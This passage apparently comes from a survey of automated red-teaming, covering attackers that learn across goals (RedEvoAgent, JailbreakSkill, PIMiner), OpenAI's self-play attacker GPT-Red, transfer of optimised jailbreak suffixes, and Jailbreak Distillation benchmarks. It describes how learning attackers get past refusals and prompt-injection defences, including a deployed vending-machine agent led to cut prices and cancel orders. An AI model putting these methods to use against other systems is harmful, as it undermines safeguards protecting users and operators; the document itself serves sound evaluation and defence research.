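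Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared RedCodeAgent with their own system. On AgentHarm, against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, RedCodeAgent scored 37.5, compared with 67.9 for FlipAttack alone and 47.7 for the bare request. They conclude that retrieving similar attacks didn't help in this setting. Similar cases don't necessarily need the same attack, and a long record doesn't show which steps mattered.

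But a comparison with FlipAttack can't isolate the effect of memory, since a poor choice of tools would produce the same result. RedEvoAgent without a skill scored 34.3 in this setting, and it has no memory that could have lowered its score. RedCodeAgent's score might have been just as low with its memory turned off.

Guo and colleagues did run that test on their own targets, attacking 810 cases in random order with and without the memory. The memory raised the success rate from 61.2% to 70.3% against a programming agent called OpenCodeInterpreter, and from 68.0% to 77.8% against a second agent. So retrieved attacks can help, even if they didn't help much in the later test.

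Two further results suggest that most of this benefit comes from closely related cases. The 810 cases cover 27 kinds of risk, with 30 cases each. When the attacker could retrieve successes only from the same kind of risk, it succeeded 72.5% of the time against OpenCodeInterpreter and 75.9% against the other agent, about as often as when it could use all 27 kinds. Starting with 36 successful attacks in memory didn't help either (70.9% instead of 72.5%), apparently because the attacker found enough useful examples on its own.

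### When further learning makes an attacker worse

One of RedEvoAgent's skills did worse on the test cases after more rounds of learning. On AgentHarm, with MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the second-round skill scored 18.5 on the validation cases and 28.8 on the test cases. The program accepted the fourth-round skill because its validation score rose to 28.1, but its test score fell to 20.8.

This is *overfitting*, in which a learner adapts to the examples it has seen and does worse on others. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the earlier skill told the attacker to try many tools once each, while the later one told it to use two favourite tools repeatedly. The later approach suited the validation cases but not the more varied test cases.

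AgentHarm's validation set has only 20 cases, so two cases going from no harm to the maximum score would raise the average by ten points, slightly more than the apparent improvement of 9.6. The program also runs four rounds, and in each it could accept a skill that scored well only by luck. A larger validation set would reduce this risk but require more runs.

JailbreakSkill has weaker protection against mistakes by the judge. It keeps a new strategy after a single success on the goals that prompted it, so one mistake is enough to add a useless strategy to its library. The ranking rule should rank that strategy lower as failures accumulate, but the attacker has to use calls on it first.

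### Reusing a skill with another attacker or harness

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also gave the ASB skill for MiniMax-M2.5 to two other attacker models without further learning. It raised the success rate from 89.7% to 95.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 83.3% to 90.6% for Qwen3-4B. When they kept GPT-4o mini as the attacker and changed the target from Claude Code to Codex, the skill raised the rate from 80.8% to 90.5%. A skill developed on Codex itself reached 92.8%, so most of the benefit carried over.

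These tests all used the same target model, so they don't show that the skill would work on a different one. The choice of attacker model mattered nearly as much as learning did. Without any skill, the small open model Qwen3-8B had a success rate 12 points higher than GPT-4o mini's, a gap almost as large as GPT-4o mini's improvement from learning. *RedDarwin* (2026) likewise found that a strategy library's value depends on which attacker uses it. Of two coding agents given the same set of attack strategies, one benefited more than the other.

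The prompt-injection study *Agent Against Agent* (2026) provides more useful evidence about new target models. Wang, Yin and colleagues built an attacker called PIMiner, which keeps a library of strategies for use on any target and shorter notes on the current one. They trained it on four models and tested it on four others, with ten attempts per case. Using both memories raised the average success rate by 19.8 points with one attacker model and 17.8 with another. Each memory also helped on its own, so lessons from the old models were useful on the new ones. The exact size of the gain is quite uncertain because there were only 21 test cases.

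### The cost of learning

RedEvoAgent uses 1,000 runs to prepare for a test of 280 cases when the target is MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code on ASB. Measuring seven tools on 80 training cases takes 560 runs. The attacker then tries the 80 training cases and 40 validation cases without a skill, which brings the total to 680 runs before it writes its first skill. Four rounds of validation add 160 runs. The program accepted two skills, and each led to another 80 training runs.

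With the runs RedEvoAgent used for learning, the attacker without a skill could have made three or four more runs at every test case. Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear whether learning was the best use of those runs. Tool calls fell from 3.0 to 1.8 per case with the skill, but even if each learning run used only one call, the attacker would need more than 800 further cases to save as many calls as the learning used. RedEvoAgent's approach makes more sense for someone who plans to attack the same target many times, or who can download a finished skill.

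Other attackers use fewer resources to learn. MemoAttack used 1,145 attempts on a separate set of goals to fill its memory. With each failure counted as 80 attempts, it then needed 16.6 attempts per goal, compared with 40.7 without the memory. At that rate, it saves as many attempts as it used to fill the memory after about 48 goals. PIMiner's training required about $20 of calls to the target models, not counting the cost of running the attacker. JailbreakSkill builds its tally during the attack, and its second stage adds an average of less than half a call per goal to analyse failures and write strategies. The calls that test the new strategies count towards its limit of 30.

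### When experience helps

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that a skill helps most when a target resists some tools more than others and no single tool already works in almost every case, and their results broadly fit this. On ASB, the attacker without a skill already succeeded in more than 96% of cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and learning added only two or three percentage points. Against MiniMax-M2.5 in Codex, no single tool exceeded a success rate of 81.1%, while the attacker with the skill reached 92.8%.

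Experience helps more when the attacker doesn't yet know which strategy works. Against MAGIC-14B, one strategy probably worked on nearly every goal, and JailbreakSkill's learned order had its largest gain over a random order, 24 points. An attacker that already knew to start with that strategy, perhaps from reading the right paper, would have gained almost nothing.

An attacker also needs some successes to learn from. PIMiner used its full library against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in only one case in each of two tests (4.8% and 3.3%). JailbreakSkill also had too few successes against GPT-5.4 for its tally to help much, until the second stage found a strategy that worked on many goals. A target can therefore resist a learning attacker for a long time and then become much more vulnerable after a single discovery.

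## GPT-Red: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

JailbreakSkill and RedEvoAgent store their experience as tallies and written advice, which a person could read, copy or delete. In July 2026, OpenAI published details of GPT-Red, an attacker that stores its experience in its weights. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it on a very large scale by having it attack other OpenAI models.

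Most of the evidence on GPT-Red concerns prompt injection, not refusals. The training included jailbreaks, but *GPT-Red* lists them among the areas that received less training, along with images and longer conversations. The results show how an attacker can benefit from experience stored in its weights, but the evidence on how far they apply to refusal robustness comes mainly from a smaller study and OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6.

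OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. An indirect injection is text hidden in something an agent reads, as in the earlier sections. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break one of the developer's rules, such as never revealing a certain PIN.

### How attacker and defenders train each other

OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models at the same time, a method called *self-play*. For indirect injections, each round works roughly like this:

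1. The program picks a defender, an ordinary task for it, such as a web search or some coding, and a forbidden outcome, such as sending private data to an outside server.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text. This is usually a single tool result, such as an email, or a few unprotected files.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft. It can do this many times before it submits a final version.
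4. Automatic checks give the attack no reward if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The defender resumes its task and reads the final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the forbidden outcome happens, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights of both models.

GPT-Red is rewarded only for its final attack, so failed attempts along the way don't count against it. The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise avoid every attack by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, familiar attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find others. In a smaller trial, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when it found a new one. Simple attacks came first, and elaborate ones,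 such as text that imitates the target's reasoning, appeared only later in training.

The full run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published safety training run. GPT-Red also had unusually good access to the defender. It sometimes received a full record of what the defender did after reading a draft attack, and it often received the probabilities the defender assigned to each token of its answer. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to working, and most outsiders can't see them.

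### Sequential and independent calls

Step 3 assumes that an attacker gains from seeing how its earlier drafts failed. The researchers tested this with an internal model that doesn't refuse requests and had no training in red-teaming. In one version, the attacker called the target repeatedly and saw each response before writing the next attack. In the other, it made the same number of independent attempts. The goal in both was a direct injection against a GPT-5 model.

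More calls raised the success rate in both versions, but the sequential attacker did better for the same number of calls, and its lead was largest when it had many calls. This result agrees with R3's ablation, in which an attacker that forgot its rejections did worse. It also adds the comparison with plain repeated sampling that Novikova and colleagues had left to future work.

As with R3, some of the benefit may come from avoiding repetition. The sequential attacker also received more information per call. The experiment concerns only memory within a single goal, not between goals.

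### Later attackers against earlier defenders

An attacker trained through self-play could get better at beating the latest defender while forgetting how to beat older ones, in which case its skills would not accumulate. To check for this, the researchers saved copies of the attacker and the defender at several points in a trial run and tested them against each other.

Later attackers did better against nearly all the saved defenders, early and late, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills while adding new ones. This is a direct sign that experience accumulated in the weights, although the result covers only one kind of task, direct injection.

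The defender has to keep learning for this to work. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it practised on and did worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack.

### People, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red

GPT-Red was tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. Its training included neither the scenarios nor their goals. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

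Training explains only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of calls, so its training made it more effective. But it also tended to make more calls, so the difference in their overall success rates reflects both skill and the number of calls.

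People did far better in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, where at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The two contests had different targets and rules, and the chance that somebody in a crowd succeeds is much higher than a typical participant's chance. OpenAI's researchers don't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, and they note that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

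GPT-Red has also attacked a deployed AI agent, from the company Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. One objection to such attacks is that a live service would suspend an attacker after too many suspicious requests. Practice in a simulation weakens that objection because the attacker can make its failed attempts there.

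### Ten data thefts in sequence

One test did let GPT-Red carry lessons from goal to goal, as a library does. The researchers gave it ten scenarios that weren't in its training, in which it had to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. GPT-Red worked on all ten in a single run, chose which to attack next and could apply what it had learned from the earlier ones. GPT-5.5, which hadn't been trained as an attacker, was given the same task and tools. Each attacker made three separate runs.

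GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the hard ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks as it did more work. OpenAI measured work by the amount of text each attacker produced, not by the number of calls to the target.

Both attackers had a memory, so the difference between them measures the effect of training. To measure the effect of memory, the researchers would also have had to run each attacker without a record of the other scenarios. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the test used only ten scenarios of one kind and one small target model. GPT-5.5's stall is still informative, because it could carry lessons forward. It apparently learned little from the easy scenarios that worked on the hard ones, much as JailbreakSkill's tally was of little use against GPT-5.4 until a new strategy was found.

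### Familiar and unfamiliar goals

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an attacker's training carries over to new kinds of goal. The researchers, at NVIDIA, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write an attack from a plain description of a goal. A larger model supplied specific examples of the goal and ideas for disguising the request. The attacker wrote each attack without seeing any response from the target, so during the test it could rely only on its instructions and weights.

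Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on other kinds. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on those other kinds, a gain of 17 points.

The true gap may be smaller, because the two sets of goals had different judges. On familiar goals, a language model graded the answers with the same written criteria that had determined the attacker's rewards, so some of the 85% could come from learning to satisfy those criteria. On unfamiliar goals, the judges were mostly simple programs that look for particular patterns, which can miss a success that takes another form. On some of these goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because their instructions no longer matched what the program checked for.

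But the attacker also seems to have specialised too much. Its success on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, whereas its success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier. RedEvoAgent's written skill had the same problem after its fourth round. GPT-Red did well on the competition's new goals, perhaps because it had trained on a much wider range of tasks. However, no one has compared the two attackers on the same test.

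### How training narrows the attacks

OpenAI's first self-play runs used a single defender, and the attacker often ended up using one narrow class of attack. The researchers found that adding more defenders, especially ones that resist different attacks, pushed the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders. The attacks it found for each defender often failed when the researchers tried them on the other eight. So a saved attack may be of little use against another model, while skill at probing models carries over much better. Transfer also depends on the strength of the new target. When the researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models that weren't used in that training, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. *Adaptive Adversaries*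 had found similarly uneven transfer between GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a study of refusals, looked for the cause of the narrowing. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights attacked Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, using goals from AdvBench. In each of 24 rounds, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals and earned a reward for every success.

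Tava measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If d(b,u) is the average distance between attacks on goal b after round u, the share of the original variety that remains is

V(u) = Σ_b d(b,u) / Σ_b d(b,0)

A value of 1 means that the attacks on each goal differ as much as they did before training. The table shows V and the success rate on 26 goals that weren't used in training. Tava measured success against the original Phi-4-mini, even when the defender had learned during the run.

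| | Defender also learns | Defender fixed | Defender learns, attacker learns at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety left after 12 rounds | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Variety left after 24 rounds | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| First attack succeeds, after 24 rounds | 96% | 77% | 50% |

A defender that learns seems to delay the narrowing without preventing it. By the last few rounds of the first run, more than 80% of the attacks in each round began with the same four words. The attacker had largely abandoned other openings, even though attacks that used them still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks that used the common opening.

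This probably happens because the attacker is rewarded only for success, not for variety. An approach with a small advantage earns slightly more reward, so the attacker uses it more often in the next round. Tava considers this the most likely cause but didn't test it by changing the reward. Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety. In some cases this produced attackers that were more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed.

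Each column of the table comes from a single run. The first two runs had already diverged after two rounds, when their set-ups were still identical, so chance may account for some of the difference at round 12. The attacks also grew longer during training, which explains part of the fall in variety. Slower learning may not preserve variety. When Tava compared the runs at points where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the half-speed attacker had 0.75 of its variety left, while the faster one that trained against a learning defender had 0.93.

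An evaluation has a serious problem if its attacker stops varying its attacks. An attacker that has settled on one approach will score highly against a model that hasn't been exposed to it and close to zero against a model trained to resist it, whatever other weaknesses that model has. Such an attacker is almost as predictable as a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI's researchers report that GPT-Red's attacks remain varied, but they base this mainly on reading the attacks.

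In Tava's study, with one attack per goal against the same target, the untrained attacker succeeded on one goal out of 26 and the trained attacker on 25. Both are one-shot scores, and the only difference was what the attacker had learned beforehand, which took almost 37,000 calls. The target was a small open model, which is much easier to attack than a leading one, but the result shows that experience in the weights can help an attacker get past refusals, including on goals it hasn't practised.

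### What GPT-5.6 gained from the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to improve its own models, and had used weaker versions for this purpose for about six months. It trained GPT-5.6 partly on prompt injections that GPT-Red had written, using only the weaker half of those attacks. It reserved the strongest half for testing, along with some sets of tasks and every task for coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Grading errors made a perfect score impossible in some tests, so the true failure rate is probably lower than these figures imply.

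They then let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6, using the scenarios from the human competition. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. In August, OpenAI added results for all three versions of the model to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% against Sol, the flagship, 3.32% against Terra, and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Only 0.05% of direct injections succeeded against Sol.

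The 84% for GPT-5.1 and the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol count different things, so comparing them does not show that the risk has fallen by more than 95%.

| Attack | Target | What the figure counts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios with a success | 84% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | GPT-5.6 Sol | Successes per call | 3.77% |
| GPT-Red, direct | GPT-5.6 Sol | Successes per call | 0.05% |
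| Saved human attacks, indirect | GPT-5.6 | Successes per saved attack | 0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the success rate in the August results as successful attacks divided by all calls to the target, so every failed draft before a success lowers the rate. An attacker that broke every scenario once, after an average of 27 calls, would score 3.7%. A low rate could also mean that all the successes came from a few weak scenarios. To learn how many scenarios an attacker can eventually break, an evaluator needs the attack success rate at a stated number of calls, which these figures don't provide.

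These results support comparisons between models in the same test. GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The rate at which models resisted attacks that imitate their own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 lost none of its general ability and doesn't achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI ran the competition scenarios without the extra safeguards that protect its products, so a real attacker would face a harder task.

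The last row of the table shows the weakness of fixed tests. None of the human attacks from the competition still work on GPT-5.6 (the judge wrongly counted one as a success), but GPT-Red still succeeds in the same kind of scenario. OpenAI's older test of known injections through connected apps has almost no room left to show an improvement, because GPT-5.4 already resisted 99.8% of those attacks. On a harder fixed test, with attacks through search results and other tools, GPT-5.4 scored 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%.

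### An attacker from the same laboratory

OpenAI trained the attacker, the target and many of the judges. Its tests use scenarios that weren't in GPT-5.6's training, but the attacker is still GPT-Red, which also supplied the training attacks. A low success rate shows that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker that has learned different methods of attack.

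The order of training also favoured the target. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red. In the self-play trial, later attackers usually beat earlier defenders. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 would therefore probably succeed more often than GPT-Red does, and it would give a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Outsiders can't run GPT-Red. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI considers it too dangerous to release. That is reasonable for an attacker that works on many models, but it means other researchers have to build their own before they can check the results. TechRepublic notes that independent tests are still needed to show how well GPT-5.6's results carry over to other applications.

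Some outside evidence suggests that models from leading laboratories have become much harder to attack in this way. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret, and has noticed similar progress elsewhere. Willison still advises against using such a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would put that chance below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But this calculation doesn't apply to an attacker that learns from earlier attempts, because its chance of success may rise as it learns.

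GPT-Red has also found prompt injections that could spread from one agent to another like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes simulated agents copying the injections into their own emails and files, from which they could reach other agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist these injections.

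### From prompt injection to refusals

GPT-5.6's progress on prompt injection did not extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI's jailbreak test uses attackers that adapt over several turns, without the filters that protect the finished product. In the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol does about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August, again finds the new models comparable to recent ones. OpenAI treats these results as a rough guide because it is still changing the test, but an improvement as large as the one on prompt injection would probably have shown up.

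An independent multi-turn test by Wei and colleagues also shows that GPT-5.6 Luna was still fairly easy to jailbreak. The X-Teaming attack succeeded on at least 22% of goals against it. GPT-Red's 2.94% success rate against the same model is measured per call, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

The simplest explanation is that GPT-Red had less practice at jailbreaks, so models trained against it learned less about resisting them. Resisting jailbreaks is also harder to reduce to a general rule. A model can resist injections by ignoring any instruction from a source that has no authority to give it. A jailbreak comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, so the model has to judge whether the request itself is harmful. This is also harder to reward in training, because a judge must decide how much an answer would really help someone do harm, whereas a program can often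 check whether an agent sent a file or revealed a PIN.

OpenAI used other methods to find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Before the release, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. These correspond to the common strategy in the 16-strategy example, which makes a learning attacker so efficient. OpenAI fixes each jailbreak it learns of and then retests the system against it.

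OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted jailbreaks better. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also more robust to prompt injection, and that the company checked its progress on jailbreaks with its latest internal attackers. Training can evidently improve refusals a great deal within a few months. It is unclear whether attackers like GPT-Red produced that improvement, since OpenAI doesn't break down the gain by method.

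## Jailbreak Distillation and Claudini: carrying attacks from one model to another

GPT-Red practised on OpenAI's own models before it attacked newer ones. Most attackers can't practise so freely on a closed model, but they can practise on an open one and hope that what they learn also works on the closed one.

How well an attack carries over to a new model depends on what the attacker reuses. A finished *prompt* takes a single call to try, but it may depend on quirks of the old model. A *strategy* depends less on the old model because the attacker writes new prompts from it. A *search method*, such as TAP, depends even less on the old model because the attacker starts the search over for each target. That can take many calls, but it may find weaknesses that the old model didn't have.

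### Optimised suffixes from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to develop suffixes, strings added after a harmful request, that also worked on several commercial models. Their success depended heavily on which open models were used. Suffixes developed only on Vicuna succeeded on at most 2.6% of goals against Claude 1, while one developed on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, succeeded on 37.6%. Against GPT-4, adding Guanaco lowered the rate from 34.5% to 29.1%. Success against commercial models rose during the first half of the 500 optimisation steps, then fell as the suffix became too specialised.

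Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so well on GPT models partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) supports this kind of explanation. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked reliably on the first model and if the two models represented text internally in similar ways. Training the first model on the second one's answers made the models more similar, even when none of those answers responded to harmful requests.

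Suffixes transfer much less well to recent models from other companies. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used Zou and colleagues' method to develop prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, making some strings for one task and others for a range of tasks. They kept only the strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

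| Target | String made for one task | String made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (practice model) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the strings kept about a third to three quarters of their success rate, even on far larger models. They almost stopped working on models outside the family. The comparison with 2023 isn't exact, because these are prompt injections and Hofer and colleagues practised on a single small model. Zou and colleagues' result for Claude 1 suggests that more practice models might have helped.

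*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI, offers a reason for the decline. Optimised strings still work, but they transfer less well from open models because companies' training methods now differ more.

But the summary of another interview, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* from September 2026, mentions jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It doesn't name the models or say when this happened. The guest, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Zou, which fits the description, so the remark is probably about that result and isn't evidence that such transfer still works.

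### Attacks that beat robust models travel furthest

Transfer also depends on direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model, which refuses more reliably, worked better on a Qwen model than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

Attacks written by people show the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Contestants could adapt ideas that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

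Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had succeeded against a Qwen model but worked on no closed model. They released these attacks because none had transferred, so the count is weak evidence of how often attacks fail to transfer.

An attacker who practises on a weak open model may therefore learn little that helps against a well-defended one. The most useful experience comes from attacking a robust target, where successes are scarce and the provider may be watching. Once somebody has found an attack that works there, others can easily try it on weaker models.

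Evaluators can also reuse attacks found on one model to test others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Its organisers, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART. With one query per goal, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of goals, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly all goals for most models.

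ART is a fixed test, but it contains what a large crowd learned in a month. Some of its success comes from selection, since the organisers chose up to five attacks that had already worked for each combination of model and goal. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini are better evidence of transfer, because neither model had been in the contest and the attacks worked well on both.

### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a fixed test

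Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, build a similar test for refusals without human attackers. Their method has four steps:

1. Run existing automatic attacks on a few *development models*, using a list of harmful goals.
2. Collect all the prompts that the attacks produce.
3. Try each prompt on every development model and count how many it beats.
4. Keep the best prompts, freeze them, and send the same set to every model under evaluation.

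Jailbreak Distillation uses 200 HarmBench goals and four small open models, two from the Llama family and one each from Gemma and OLMo. The main version uses four attacks, including TAP, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, and keeps 500 prompts. A second version uses four multi-turn attacks.

The table gives averages over ten models not used to choose the prompts. The middle column is the share of prompts that succeeded. The last column is the share of goals on which at least one prompt succeeded, which is closer to the attack success rate defined earlier.

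| Test | Prompts that succeed | Goals with a success |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| DAN, a set of old role-play templates | 27.4% | 42.1% |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Random choice from the collected prompts | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| Prompts that beat the most development models | 81.8% | 66.9% |
| Best prompts for each goal | 73.3% | 85.4% |

Jailbreak Distillation reports a headline success rate of 81.8%, more than four times HarmBench's. But the prompts that produced it cover only 77.5% of the goals, because prompts that work on every development model tend to be for easy requests. By coverage, this selection does no better than a random one. Choosing the best prompts for each goal in turn gives a slightly lower success rate per prompt but covers many more goals.

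The comparison with random choice shows how much experience on the development models helps. Both selections contain 500 prompts from the same collection, and each prompt gets one call. Choosing prompts based on which had worked before raised the success rate per prompt from 53.1% to 73.3%, even though the selection covered every goal. The share of goals achieved rose from 66.7% to 85.4%, but this gain is harder to interpret because the random selection spreads its prompts unevenly across goals and misses 5% of them.

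So a fixed list of prompts that isn't adapted to the target can still benefit a great deal from accumulated experience. Many one-shot evaluations get low scores partly because of their choice of prompts. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues didn't include the same attacks run directly on each of the ten targets in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much more an adaptive attacker would have achieved.

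### Does the fixed set favour some models?

A benchmark built from Llama's and Gemma's weaknesses might be unfair to other members of those families. To test this, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues removed each family from the development models in turn and rebuilt the benchmark. The success rate fell from 93.8% to 93.6% against a large Llama 3.1 model, and from 90.2% to 88.6% against a larger Gemma 2 model. They also built a set that shared no prompts with the original, and it changed the order of only four of the 45 pairs among the ten models.

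That is a stable ranking, but a more successful attack doesn't necessarily distinguish models better. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues calculated the share of model pairs whose scores had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. It was 71.1% for the prompts that worked on the most development models, 75.6% for HarmBench and 84.4% for the best prompts for each goal. If nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the scores bunch at the top, just as scores on bare requests bunch near zero.

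Jailbreak Distillation also reports success rates above 60% for the 81.8% selection on all 13 models tested, including OpenAI's o1. However, in its check on model families, the rate was only 7.0% for Llama3-8B-RR, which ranked as the safest model.

"RR" refers to the training method behind Circuit Breakers, a defence that failed on every HarmBench goal when Nasr and colleagues retested it. The distilled prompts came from models without this defence and barely revealed that weakness. A model that resists the experience stored in a benchmark can still fail badly against an attacker that gains new experience on the model itself.

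### How quickly a fixed set ages

A fixed set of attacks becomes less effective as newer models learn to resist it. Developers may train on the attacks or make their models more robust in general. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tried their attacks on newer versions of the development models, and the prompts still worked. They succeeded 97.4% of the time against a Gemma 3 model, compared with 90.2% against the older Gemma 2 model. But the benchmark was new, so nobody had yet had a chance to train a model on it.

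*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer models. Safety training wasn't the only reason for low rates, as some small models couldn't follow a jailbreak's complicated instructions. A more capable model may follow them and so be easier to attack.

When the industry group MLCommons assembled a benchmark from published attacks, it couldn't reproduce some of their reported success rates. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), its researchers had tried several settings of each attack on separate development prompts and kept the most successful settings. Several attacks were years old, and newer models may resist them. The original papers also used different criteria for success, so stricter judging may explain part of the decline.

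Attacks can stop working on the best-defended models within a year. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, none of the human attacks saved from a late-2025 contest worked on GPT-5.6. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) suggests this can happen even faster. It tested a new jailbreak called JARC in May 2026, reported it to developers, and later tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol alongside four older attacks. The older attacks either achieved almost nothing or were blocked before reaching the model. JARC was much weaker than it had been on the models tested in May, though one version still worked on some goals. The follow-up used a different model and came after the disclosure, so it can't separate the effect of a specific fix from general progress.

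Exact strings are especially likely to fail when the model changes. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that usually worked on an open model never worked on a version of the same model with a small set of added weights. *Snare* proposes a new defence, so this result probably isn't typical of ordinary updates.

Attacks don't age steadily, however. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the persuasion attack PAP did far better in Franco's tests against Claude Fable 5.1 than against the older Fable 5, though a newer attacker model may explain part of the difference. PAP reuses persuasion techniques rather than exact prompts, and the techniques may work for longer than any particular wording.

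A developer who sees a falling score on a public set therefore can't tell whether the model has learned to resist attacks in general or only those prompts. With Jailbreak Distillation, the developer can rebuild the set from the same goals and attacks, keep the new prompts private, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model resists the public prompts but not the private ones, it has probably learned to recognise the public set.

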